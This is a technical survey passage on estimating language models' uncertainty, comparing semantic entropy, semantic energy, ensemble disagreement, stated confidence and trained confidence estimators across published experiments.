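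Now suppose all ten answers name Almaty. They form one group with a probability of 1, so SE = −1 · ln 1 = 0. Ten answers that all name Astana also give 0, so a confident error and secure knowledge both get the lowest possible uncertainty score.

The entropy also differs from the share of the largest group. Splits of 7–3, 7–2–1 and 7–1–1–1 all give the leading answer a share of 0.7, but their entropies are 0.61, 0.80 and 0.94. The share lies between 0 and 1 and could be a probability of being right. The entropy can rank questions, but it isn't a probability, so its calibration can't be measured until someone uses graded examples to convert it to one.

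### The 2024 experiments

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The questions came from five datasets covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google search queries and elementary mathematics. The models answered each question in one sentence, without source passages. The table gives the AUROC for predicting whether the main answer was right, averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset.

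| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True), with up to 20 graded examples in the prompt | 0.698 |
| Entropy over exact wordings, normalised for length | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's final hidden state | 0.687 |

Grouping answers by meaning raised AUROC by about 0.10 over plain entropy. The method's AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes, while the trained classifier got worse on datasets it had not seen in training. The discrete version of the method did about as well as the full one. These models are now several generations old, so the comparison between methods is more informative than the scores.

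A long passage makes many claims, and two versions may differ only because they mention different facts. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-documented people into 150 factual claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and each claim's score was the average semantic entropy across its questions. This score ranked true claims above false ones better than P(True) or directly asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true.

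Farquhar and colleagues intend semantic entropy to detect only "confabulations", which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, so that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed can change them. For instance, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the correct mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. They exclude consistent errors learned from false training data, systematic failures of reasoning, and falsehoods that training has rewarded. They also argue that confabulations must be a major class of error, because semantic entropy beat a classifier that could in principle detect every kind. That inference is weak because the classifier had only 400 training examples per dataset and may simply have been poor.

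### Costs, temperature and grouping

Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much compute as generating one, and a reasoning model has to repeat its reasoning each time. Grouping the answers adds more calls to a language model. It takes 9 comparisons, or 18 entailment judgements, if all ten answers agree, and 45 comparisons, or up to 90 judgements, if they all differ. The estimate is still coarse, because an answer that the model gives 10% of the time will be missing from ten samples in about 35% of cases.

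Agreement also depends on the sampling temperature. If each city in the example is a single token, a temperature of 0.5 changes the probabilities from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, and lowers the entropy from 0.80 to 0.35. A temperature of 2 lowers the largest probability to 0.52 and raises the entropy to 1.02. Temperature matters less for ranking, and Farquhar and colleagues did not find their method especially sensitive to the sampling scheme. But Astana's chance of being right can't be both 0.70 and 0.91, so anyone who reads agreement as a probability has to specify a temperature.

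Grouping answers requires deciding which differences matter. LLaMA 2 gave the launch date of the broadcaster BSkyB's digital service as "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others. The full date entails the year, but the year does not entail the full date, so the procedure put them in separate groups and wrongly flagged a confabulation. If one group has twice as many answers as the other, the entropy is 0.64 nats, even though no two answers conflict.

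For computer programs, grouping by text can make the score useless. In *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026) used semantic entropy to decide which programs to accept, with a cutoff that let through 5% of the wrong ones. When an entailment model grouped the programs, the cutoff let through only about 5% of the right ones, no better than chance. When they ran the programs and grouped those with identical outputs, it let through between 18% and about 40% of the right ones, depending on the model.

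### When agreement should equal accuracy

Nakkiran and colleagues define exactly what it would mean for agreement to equal accuracy. Let B be a function that assigns each answer s to a meaning. The model's probability for meaning k is then the total over all its wordings:

π(k | x) = Σ p(s | x), summed over every s with B(s) = k

The confidence is the largest of these values. Calibration at the level of meaning requires this confidence to match how often the most likely meaning is right. In their experiments, B was a strong language model that reduced each reply to a short standard answer, and they estimated π from samples at temperature 1.

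Their theory predicts such calibration for base models that can easily estimate, before writing the first word, how likely their answer is to have each meaning. This estimate concerns the model's own answer, so it doesn't require information about which answer is correct. They prove that a model with such estimates throughout its answer would need little extra computation to correct its confidence. A model can usually make this estimate for a direct question, but may not be able to for a problem that takes several steps of reasoning, because it can't predict its conclusion before working it out.

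In these experiments, only base models that answered without reasoning first were reliably calibrated. Most people use post-trained models, often with reasoning. For those models, agreement among sampled answers may still be a good way to rank answers by how likely they are to be correct, but it needs to be corrected using graded examples before anyone reads it as a probability.

Even a calibrated model is calibrated only on average over a particular set of questions. If its most common answer makes up 95% of the repeated answers to each of 1,000 questions, about 50 of those most common answers will be wrong. A test made up of only those 50 questions would show the same model with 95% agreement and zero accuracy. Calibration on ordinary trivia therefore does not show that a model will be calibrated on questions chosen because they mislead people.

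### Ambiguous questions

Answers can also differ because a question has several good ones. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, give the example of asking how many levels Pac-Man has, where the answer could be 256, the total, or 21, the number before the difficulty stops rising. For this question, an error predictor that used only semantic entropy put the chance of a wrong answer at 73.8%. In their data, the error rate rose clearly with semantic entropy on questions with little ambiguity but hardly changed with it on very ambiguous ones. Ambiguous questions make up over half of AmbigQA, a dataset of real search queries, and about 16% of TriviaQA.

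Yadkori and colleagues proposed a measure in 2024 that tries to separate ambiguity from ignorance by iterative prompting. The program asks the question, puts the model's answer into the prompt and asks again. If the model knows of two good answers, its first reply should not affect its second. If it is guessing, it may follow whatever the prompt already contains. The score is the mutual information between the two replies:

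I(a₁; a₂) = Σ p(a₁, a₂) ln [ p(a₁, a₂) / (p(a₁) p(a₂)) ]

The question of when the Philadelphia Eagles won the Super Bowl has two fair answers, 2017 and 2018. A model that has learned both might give each year half the time, regardless of its first reply. All four pairs of replies then have a probability of 0.25, and the mutual information between the first and second replies is 0. A model that has learned neither might pick one of the two years at random and then repeat it. Two pairs then have a probability of 0.5 each, and the mutual information is ln 2, or 0.69. The semantic entropy of the first replies is 0.69 in both cases. Mutual information can never exceed the entropy of the replies, so it is also 0 when a model always gives the same wrong answer.

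The measure did badly when Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested it. They judged each score by its prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 for rejecting answers at random and 1 for rejecting every wrong answer first. They also tried adding information about ambiguity, either from labels in the data or from a classifier trained to predict those labels. The table shows results for Qwen3-14B, where a small network predicted error from each score.

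| Dataset | Score | Alone | With predicted ambiguity | With ambiguity labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | Semantic entropy | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| | Iterative prompting | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| | Highest answer probability | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| TriviaQA | Semantic entropy | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| | Iterative prompting | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| | Highest answer probability | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

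A much simpler score, the highest probability of any sampled answer, beat semantic entropy on both datasets. Staliūnaitė and colleagues conclude that information about ambiguity helps predict errors, and the gains with labels on AmbigQA support this. But predicted ambiguity helped more than the labels did, even though the classifier was only moderately accurate, with an AUROC of 0.73 on AmbigQA and 0.62 on TriviaQA. They suggest that a graded probability is more useful than a yes-or-no label. The classifier also received statistics about the groups of sampled answers, so it may instead have picked up signs of error as well as ambiguity. That would explain why its predictions nearly tripled the iterative-prompting score on TriviaQA while the labels had no effect.

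### Confident errors

*Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports that when all of Qwen3-8B's sampled answers to a question agreed, they were wrong 44% of the time on a Chinese set of short factual questions and 25% of the time on TriviaQA. For Baidu's ERNIE-21B-A3B, the figures were 23% and 14%.

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. They also trained probes on the models' internal activations, using answers labelled right or wrong. The table gives the AUROC of each method.

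| Model | Semantic entropy | P(True) | Trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.94 |

Semantic entropy performed close to chance for all four models. Cho and colleagues attribute this to misconceptions that the models assert confidently, so any measure computed from the output reflects what the model believes rather than whether it is true. Other researchers have trained probes that predict semantic entropy without sampling several answers, but these probes have the same weakness.

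The size of the gap is harder to interpret, because some of it may come from the test's design. The trained probes scored right and wrong answers that the dataset supplied for each question, not answers the models had written. Semantic entropy gives one value per question, so it can't separate two supplied answers to the same question. The advantage was also specific to misconceptions, since on three ordinary datasets P(True) reached 0.93 to 0.95 with Qwen2 7B, about as high as the scores from internal activations. None of the four models is recent, and two are versions of GPT-2, which is very weak by current standards.

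A model can even make a confident error on a question it usually answers correctly. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, searched for such cases in Llama, Mistral and Gemma models. They counted a model as knowing an answer if it was right in all six attempts, one choosing the most likely token at each step and five sampled at temperature 0.5. They then reworded the prompt in ordinary ways, such as asking for an accurate reply. Across several kinds of rewording, the models got 4% to 14% of the known answers wrong. Mistral, for example, had correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean, but put it in the Pacific when asked to be precise.

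Simhi and colleagues then measured how certain the models were when they made errors despite knowing the answer, using the probability of the first token, its lead over the second most likely token, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they set the cutoff that best separated right answers from errors. Between 9% and 43% of the errors made despite knowledge still fell on the certain side of the cutoff. With semantic entropy, the share was 11% on TriviaQA and 20% on Natural Questions for Mistral's base model, and 23% and 31% for its instruction-tuned version.

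Rewording the question might catch some of these errors. Simhi and colleagues compared the confident errors that each model made under different types of prompt, using an overlap score that is 0 for no shared errors and 1 for identical sets. On Natural Questions, with semantic entropy as the measure of certainty, the average overlap was 0.13 to 0.27, compared with 0.04 to 0.10 for randomly chosen errors. Confident errors persisted across prompt types more often than randomly chosen errors, but most of those found under one type of prompt were not confident errors under another. Repeated sampling from a single prompt can't detect this because the prompt stays the same.

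### Whether disagreement reveals missing knowledge

Researchers disagree about whether semantic entropy detects a lack of knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues say that it detects errors caused by missing knowledge, and *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) also links arbitrary, inconsistent answers to insufficient knowledge. Ma and colleagues argue that semantic entropy captures only aleatoric uncertainty, which they describe as randomness in generation, and misses epistemic uncertainty. Wei and colleagues similarly argue that, with a single model, the formula that splits total uncertainty into these two parts has no epistemic term.

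Part of the dispute is about terminology, since that formula counts all uncertainty within a model as aleatoric, even when it comes from missing knowledge. A model with no information about a person's birthday would give different dates when sampled repeatedly, and its semantic entropy would rightly be high. In Ma and colleagues' own tests, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.77 on factual questions, which would be surprising if it could not detect missing knowledge.

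Ma and colleagues are right, however, that low entropy does not show that a model knows the answer. Semantic entropy detects ignorance only when the ignorance makes the answers vary. A model may also know the answer when entropy is high. Most of the errors that Simhi and colleagues found on known questions came with low certainty, so a model can be uncertain about a fact that it reliably gives under another prompt.

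### Semantic energy

Ma and colleagues propose looking for the missing information in the logits, the raw scores that the softmax turns into probabilities. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. For example, logits of 20 and 10 for two tokens give the first a probability of 0.99995, and so do logits of 12 and 2. Ma and colleagues argue that higher logits indicate that training covered the subject better, and that the softmax discards this information.

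Their score, semantic energy, uses the same samples and groups as semantic entropy. For a group C among n sampled answers, where answer i has Tᵢ tokens and z is the logit of each token it contains,

U(C) = −(1/n) Σ (1/Tᵢ) Σ z

The inner sum runs over the tokens of an answer and the outer sum over the answers in the group. Lower energy means greater confidence. When all the answers agree, semantic entropy is 0, but the energy can vary from question to question. The table compares the AUROC of the two scores on all questions and on those where all the answers agreed.

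| Model | Questions | Semantic entropy, all | Semantic energy, all | Semantic energy, unanimous only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Chinese factual questions | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B | Chinese factual questions | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.66 |

On the unanimous questions, semantic entropy has an AUROC of exactly 0.50, which is chance level. Semantic energy reaches 0.59 to 0.67, so the logits do contain some extra information, but it still ranks a wrong answer above a right one in at least a third of comparisons. In Staliūnaitė and colleagues' independent test with Qwen3-14B, semantic energy had a higher rejection ratio than semantic entropy on TriviaQA (0.75 against 0.64) but a slightly lower one on AmbigQA (0.39 against 0.42).

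The theory behind semantic energy also has a gap, because cross-entropy depends only on probabilities and so training does not directly fix the overall level of the logits. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that logits behave like energies only because the network's starting values and regularisation constrain them indirectly. A threshold that works for one model may therefore not work for another.

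### Disagreement among different models

Another fix is to sample from more than one model, since different models may make different mistakes. Wei and colleagues tested this on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems with hidden tests. In one example, Qwen3-8B wrote three programs with the same mistake, so its semantic entropy was 0. GLM4-9B made a different mistake, so combining the two models' programs revealed the disagreement.

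To see how often this happens, they had each model write six programs for each of the easy problems, and looked at problems where at least three of the six were wrong. Five or more programs were wrong in the same way in 31% of these problems for GLM4-9B and 49% for Qwen3-8B. When three of the six programs came from each model, the figure fell to 6%. Some fall was inevitable, because five programs could now match only if both models made the same mistake, but the drop shows that the models seldom did so.

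Their score, ensemble semantic entropy, is the entropy of the models' average distribution over groups. It has two parts:

ensemble entropy = average semantic entropy of the models + divergence between the models

This is the same split into aleatoric and epistemic parts, but it uses a few actual models instead of an imagined collection. If each of two models always gives one answer, and their answers differ, the aleatoric part is 0 and the epistemic part is ln 2, or about 0.69.

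Wei and colleagues drew 12 programs per problem, either all from one model or six from each of two models, and again set a cutoff that let through 5% of the wrong answers. Pairing each model with another raised the share of right answers let through from 40% to 72% for Qwen3-8B, from 18% to 49% for Qwen3-Coder-30B and from 41% to 60% for gpt-oss-20B.

Adding a second model had a less consistent effect on the correlation between uncertainty and the share of hidden tests passed. Adding Qwen3-Coder-30B, which had a correlation of −0.67 alone, strengthened gpt-oss-20B's correlation from −0.60 to −0.71. Adding GLM4-9B to Qwen3-8B strengthened the correlation from −0.67 to −0.74, but GLM4-9B alone already had −0.74. Pairing gpt-oss-120B with a smaller model of the same family did not strengthen the correlation. These comparisons are rough, because adding a second model also changes the programs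 being judged.

Adding a second model can also cause false alarms. If a strong model is always right on a question and a weak one is always wrong, the ensemble entropy is 0.69, the same as when both are wrong in different ways. Ensembles also don't solve the problem of ambiguity. Staliūnaitė and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Tomov and colleagues that consistency and ensembles are not guaranteed to track missing knowledge when the question is ambiguous. Wei and colleagues avoided this problem by using only problems with a single correct behaviour.

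Factual questions may differ from programming. Simhi and colleagues examined errors that Llama, Mistral and Gemma made despite knowing the answer, and found little overlap between the models, with scores of 0.09 to 0.16. A second model could therefore help catch these errors. Popular misconceptions are harder to catch this way, because models trained on similar text may all have learned the same one.

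## What is a model's stated confidence worth, before and after supervised training?

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask for one. The prompt requests an answer and the probability that it is right, and the model writes both, such as "Astana, 90%." This works with any service that returns text and takes one call instead of the ten used for sampling. But next-token training rewards a model for writing numbers that are likely to follow such a question and answer, and the people whose writing it learned from are often poor judges of their own accuracy. Two groups tested prompted confidence in 2023 and seemed to reach opposite conclusions.

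### Two early tests

In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) put factual questions to five chat models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. They report that stated confidence was usually better calibrated than the models' own probabilities. Most of the services did not reveal token probabilities, so the researchers estimated them by sampling ten answers and taking the share of the most common one. They were therefore comparing stated confidence with agreement among sampled answers.

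Tian and colleagues also asked for four guesses with a probability for each, and kept the guess with the highest probability. The idea comes from psychology research, which found that people become less overconfident after considering alternatives. The table shows GPT-4's results. Selective accuracy is the average accuracy as a system answers a growing share of the questions, starting with those where its confidence is highest. They call this measure AUC, but it differs from AUROC because it also rises when the model gets more answers right.

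| Measure | Questions | Agreement among ten samples | One guess, stated confidence | Four guesses, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | TriviaQA | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| | SciQ (science exams) | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| | TruthfulQA | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |
| Selective accuracy (higher is better) | TriviaQA | 0.950 | 0.937 | 0.959 |
| | SciQ | 0.820 | 0.843 | 0.815 |
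| | TruthfulQA | 0.462 | 0.622 | 0.619 |

Stated confidence has the lower ECE in every row, but selective accuracy hardly changes on trivia and science. Both measures clearly improve only on TruthfulQA, the set of popular misconceptions. The advantage also varied by model. Claude 1's ECE on SciQ was 0.265 when it stated a single probability, compared with 0.216 when agreement was used as the confidence measure.

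Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, tested five models on eight sets of questions, mostly arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic reasoning, with some law and business ethics. Nearly all the stated confidence values fell between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. The researchers suggest the models were imitating how people talk. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, the average ECE fell from 0.52 to 0.18, but the average AUROC rose only from 0.51 to 0.63. On grade-school mathematics, GPT-4 reasoned step by step, got 93.6% of the answers right and stated 100% confidence in every answer. Its ECE was an excellent 0.064, but its stated confidence could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

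Much of the disagreement comes from what each group compared. Tian and colleagues asked whether stated confidence was better calibrated than agreement, mainly on questions of recall. Xiong and colleagues asked whether it was good in absolute terms, mainly on questions that require reasoning, and whether it could pick out errors. GPT-4's single-guess ECE of 0.20 on SciQ and 0.35 on TruthfulQA is no better than its average in the other study. (Tian and colleagues describe their ECE as a squared error, and if they did square the gaps, the real gaps were larger still.)

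In Xiong and colleagues' tests, agreement among repeated answers was better than stated confidence at telling right answers from wrong ones. When GPT-3.5 reasoned first, its stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.56, while agreement among five runs had 0.73. The gap was widest on grade-school mathematics (0.55 against 0.93) and much smaller on professional law (0.52 against 0.66). Prompting the model for several guesses gave about the same calibration as the five runs, with an average ECE of 0.18 against 0.19.

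All these models are now old, but the narrow range of values persists. In 2026, DeepSeek V4's stated confidence about authors' ages was nearly constant. Kapoor and colleagues tested the LLaMA and Mistral families on open-ended questions and found that, when prompted for confidence, more accurate models ranked their answers slightly better but were no better calibrated.

### Reasoning before stating a number

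Tian and colleagues found that asking for step-by-step reasoning did not improve the calibration of stated confidence, but the models they tested had no special training in reasoning. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, studied the same question with DeepSeek R1-32B, a model trained to write long reasoning before it answers. They set the length of that reasoning. If the model stopped early, a program added the word "Wait" to make it continue. At the set length, the program ended the reasoning, and the model gave its answer and confidence.

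They used 270 questions, about half mathematical and nearly all the rest factual. The table gives the AUROC of stated confidence with and without brief reasoning. The last column is for semantic entropy over ten answers written without reasoning, which used about as many tokens in total as the middle column.

| Questions | Confidence, no reasoning | Confidence, about 220 tokens | Semantic entropy |
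|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Factual | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Mathematical | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

The factual row is the most informative because reasoning raised accuracy there only from 51% to 53%, so the better ranking can't be a side effect of better answers. On mathematics, reasoning raised accuracy from 27% to 56%, and the stated confidence came close to semantic entropy only after about 3,500 tokens.

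AUROC measures how well a model's confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, although Podolak and Verma describe it as a measure of calibration. Their other figures suggest that the model remained overconfident. With up to 500 tokens of reasoning, 63% of its answers were right. Its stated confidence averaged about 95% when it was right and 80% when it was wrong, which works out to roughly 89% overall, 26 points too high.

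The improvement in ranking is compatible with Welch and colleagues' finding that reasoning makes token probabilities worse at ranking answers. The probability of the final answer reflects only the conclusion of the reasoning, while a stated confidence can also reflect the alternatives and doubts raised before it.

Podolak and Verma go further and argue that the model has no hidden estimate of its own uncertainty to report, so it has to write out the alternatives and then summarise them. As evidence, they gave DeepSeek's reasoning to a second model, GPT-4o-mini, and asked it to predict DeepSeek's answer. The entropy of those predictions detected DeepSeek's errors almost as well as DeepSeek's own confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.84 against 0.85.

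This shows that the reasoning text contains a usable signal, but not that the signal began there. The prompt told DeepSeek to keep reassessing its confidence as it reasoned, and the printed example contains remarks such as "I'm pretty confident". A second model could have picked up on those remarks, wherever they came from. The test was also small and covered only one model. Supervised training is one way to test whether a network's activations contain information about its chance of success that it has never learned to put into words.

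### Training on graded answers

Supervised training for confidence uses graded examples, each made up of a question x, the model's answer a and a grade y of 1 or 0 from a person or a program. Researchers train an estimator to output a confidence c with the smallest average loss

−[y log c + (1 − y) log(1 − c)]

This is the logarithmic score, so the best c is the fraction of right answers among the cases the estimator cannot distinguish.

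The meaning of the trained number depends on what the label records. Suppose the model that answers "Astana" 70% of the time and "Almaty" 30% of the time when asked for the capital of Kazakhstan gets half of all questions about capitals right.

| What the label records | Label for "Astana" | Label for "Almaty" | What the trained number estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grade of this answer | 1 | 0 | The chance that this answer is right |
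| The share of the model's answers to this question that are right | 0.7 | 0.7 | The chance that a newly sampled answer would be right |
| The share right among questions of this type | 0.5 | 0.5 | The success rate on this type of question |

Averaging is harmless if the estimator sees only the question. One grade and the mean of 30 grades then have the same expected value, but the mean is less noisy. With a true success rate of 0.7, the standard deviation is 0.46 for one grade and 0.08 for the mean of 30. But if the estimator also sees the answer, an averaged label teaches it to give "Astana" and "Almaty" the same score, even though only one is right.

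The average also depends on how the model picks its answer. A program that always takes the most likely answer would output "Astana" every time and be right, so a confidence of 0.7 would be too low. If the model gave a wrong city a probability of 60% and Astana 40%, the same program would always be wrong, and a confidence of 0.4 would be too high.

If the model answered "Almaty" every time, the first two labels would be 0, but a label based on how often its answers agree would be 1. Training on graded examples can therefore correct a confident error, but only if the question or answer resembles errors in the training data in some way.

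### Arithmetic

In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) were the first to train a language model to state calibrated confidence in its own answers. They used the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 and 21 kinds of arithmetic problem, which they subdivided by difficulty, for example by number of digits. They took 100 questions from each subdivision, recorded GPT-3's answers and used its accuracy on that subdivision as the confidence label for each question. This gave about 10,000 examples.

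Each label describes a type of question. One example in the data asks for 7 less than 58. GPT-3's answer, 51, is correct, but the label is 44% because GPT-3 got most questions of that type wrong. An estimator that reproduced these labels perfectly would be calibrated overall but could not separate right answers from wrong ones within a type.

For comparison, they also trained GPT-3 to give the probability of the word "True" after its answer, using the grade of that single answer as the label. They trained both versions on addition, subtraction and similar problems, then tested them on two new sets. One set was multiplication and division, and the other was questions with several right answers, such as naming any prime number below 208. The calibration error in the table is an ECE with equal numbers of answers in each bin.

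| Estimate | Several right answers: Brier | Calibration error | Multiplication and division: Brier | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, trained | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| Probability of "True", trained | 0.337 | 0.384 | 0.117 | 0.071 |
| Probability of the answer, untrained | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
| Constant chosen on the training set | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |

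Stated confidence was clearly the best measure on questions with several right answers. The probability of the answer itself does badly on these because a model divides its probability among many good answers. On multiplication and division, however, stated confidence after training had a slightly worse Brier score than a constant and the worst calibration of all. The comparison between labels is also confounded because the two trained versions differed in output format, and Lin and colleagues could stop training before overfitting only with the stated version.

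To check whether GPT-3 had merely learned that big numbers are hard, its stated confidence was compared with a simple statistical model that used only the number of digits, the operation and the number format. The simple model did worse on multiplication and division, with a Brier score of 0.177 against 0.127. On questions with several right answers, the gap was negligible, at 0.297 against 0.290, so those results give little reason to think that GPT-3 had learned more than surface features. (GPT-3's own scores in this comparison differ from those in the table.)

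The words used to express confidence did not matter. In one version, GPT-3 chose among five labels, and arbitrary names such as "john" and "sam" worked slightly better than a scale from "lowest" to "highest". After training, a confidence word takes its meaning from the examples, whatever it means in ordinary English. With only 50 examples in the prompt and no change to its weights, GPT-3 was almost as well calibrated as after fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that pretraining had already produced the relevant features.

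### Predicting success before answering

Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict P(IK), the chance that they will answer a question correctly, from the question alone. They added a small output layer, called a value head, to a base model and fine-tuned the whole network. For each question, they sampled 30 answers at temperature 1. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question marked "I know" and 10 marked "I don't know". The logarithmic loss on those 30 copies is lowest when the predicted P(IK) is 20/30, so the model learns to predict the share of its answers that are right.

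On new trivia questions, the 52-billion-parameter model's P(IK) was very well calibrated. The next table shows how well that carried over to other tasks, first after training on trivia alone and then after training on the first four tasks together. AUROC here measures how well P(IK) separates questions the model usually gets right from the others.

| Task | Trivia only: AUROC | Brier | Four tasks: AUROC | Brier |
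|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Completing a passage (LAMBADA) | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

A P(IK) estimator trained only on trivia ranked arithmetic questions extremely well, but its probabilities were poorly scaled, with a Brier score more than four times as high as after training on arithmetic. On LAMBADA, it gave low values to almost everything and had a Brier score of 0.431, far worse than the 0.25 that a constant estimate of 0.5 would get. In general, P(IK) was too low on unfamiliar tasks. More varied training helped on grade-school mathematics, which neither version had trained on, but it turned underconfidence into overconfidence.

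P(IK) also changed sensibly when the prompt included information that was absent from training, so it cannot have depended only on how hard each subject usually is. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, P(IK) rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. On mathematics problems, good hints raised P(IK) more than hints that led to a wrong answer, and irrelevant hints lowered it.

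However, a high P(IK) doesn't always mean that a model knows the subject. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of asking a model to name a composite number (one that is not prime) between 1 and 100. A model that picked whole numbers at random would be right about 75% of the time, so its true P(IK) would be 0.75 even if it had no idea what a composite number was.

### Frozen features or adapted weights

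Kapoor and colleagues asked how much of the model has to change for this training to work. They graded one answer per question, always the one made by choosing the most likely token at each step, and trained three kinds of estimator that see both the question and the answer:

- The probe is a small neural network that reads the model's last layer. The model itself stays frozen.
- The second version adds low-rank adapters (LoRA), which let training alter the model's internal features.
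- The third also uses adapters, but replaces the small network with a written question about whether the answer is correct. The confidence comes from the probabilities of the two options, "no" and "yes".

An adapter leaves a weight matrix W in place and adds a product of two thin matrices to it:

W′ = W + (α/r)·BA

The LoRA adapters had a rank r of 8 and α = 32. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, B and A together have 65,536 entries, compared with about 16.8 million in W. Training therefore adjusts few parameters, but the changes affect every layer above them.

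The training data was about 20,000 graded examples from 16 public question sets, with 2,000 held out for temperature scaling. The tests used MMLU, with and without its answer options, and covered six models: the base and chat versions of LLaMA-2 7B, LLaMA-2 13B and Mistral 7B. With the options shown, the frozen probe was enough to beat the untrained methods. When the models wrote their own answers, good results required the adapters, and the version with the written question did best.

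The abstract's claim that 1,000 graded examples suffice means that they were enough to outperform two simpler methods on open-ended questions. More examples kept improving both calibration and ranking, with smaller gains after about 5,000. The strength of the claim depends on the two simpler methods. One was an untrained true-or-false prompt. The other drew ten samples, found those that meant the same as the main answer and divided their total length-normalised likelihood by that of all ten. This sampling method was often well calibrated but ranked answers poorly. Kapoor and colleagues say that they chose its sampling settings arbitrarily because a search would have taken too much computation, so a tuned version might have done better. The true-or-false prompt ranked answers about as well as the weaker trained estimators but stayed poorly calibrated even after temperature scaling.

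Graded labels and a proper scoring rule didn't guarantee calibration. The adapters needed a second term in the loss, which penalises the tuned model for moving away from the original:

loss = −[y log c + (1 − y) log(1 − c)] + κ · JSD(p₀, q)

Here p₀ and q are the original and tuned models' distributions over the answer's tokens, κ sets the strength of the penalty, and JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two are identical:

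JSD(p₀, q) = ½ KL(p₀ ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = ½(p₀ + q)

Averaged over the six models, this term cut the ECE from 29.9% to 10.8%, while the AUROC rose only from 70.2% to 71.6%. Without it, the estimators distinguished right answers from wrong ones almost as well, but their probabilities were poorly calibrated. Overfitting is a likely reason. A scoring rule rewards accurate probabilities on average over new cases, but on a fixed training set, a flexible model can lower its loss by memorising the grades and pushing its confidence towards 0 or 1.

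The grades contain errors too. GPT-3.5 Turbo marked the open-ended answers. In a check on five subjects, its estimate of a model's accuracy differed from the human graders' estimate by 8.7 percentage points on average, and by 14.8 points in anatomy and mathematics. An estimator trained on such grades learns to predict the chance that GPT-3.5 Turbo would accept the answer.

### Transfer to new questions

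The training data contained almost no social science, yet the adapted estimators did about as well on it as on other subjects. They also generalized across question formats, though less well from multiple-choice to open-ended questions than the reverse. Even so, an adapted model trained on multiple-choice questions beat a frozen probe trained on open-ended ones when both were tested on open-ended questions. On questions with no known answer, the adapted models gave lower confidence than prompting without training did.

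Programming was a harder test because the training data contained no programming. The table compares the untrained true-or-false prompt with the adapted estimator on 62 easy programming problems.

| Model | Programs right | ECE, untrained | ECE, trained | AUROC, untrained | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 3.2% | 41.0% | 46.4% | 56.9% | 80.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 27.4% | 70.2% | 21.4% | 66.2% | 85.1% |
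| Mistral 7B Instruct | 21.0% | 52.7% | 56.1% | 47.1% | 70.2% |

Ranking improved for all three models, but calibration got worse for two of them. These figures are rough; LLaMA-2, for instance, solved only two of the 62 problems, so its AUROC depends entirely on where those two programs fell in the ranking. Still, the pattern matches what Kadavath and colleagues found for arithmetic. An estimator can rank answers well on a new kind of task while its probabilities are far off, and correcting those probabilities requires graded examples from the new task.

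Some of what transfers is information about which questions are hard. Kapoor and colleagues kept the grades in the training data but replaced the model's answers with incorrect options, so that only the question could help predict the grade. The resulting estimator did about as well as the frozen probe, but much worse than one trained on the real answers. Estimators could also predict other models' errors, so a confidence estimate need not rely on information available only to the model that answered.

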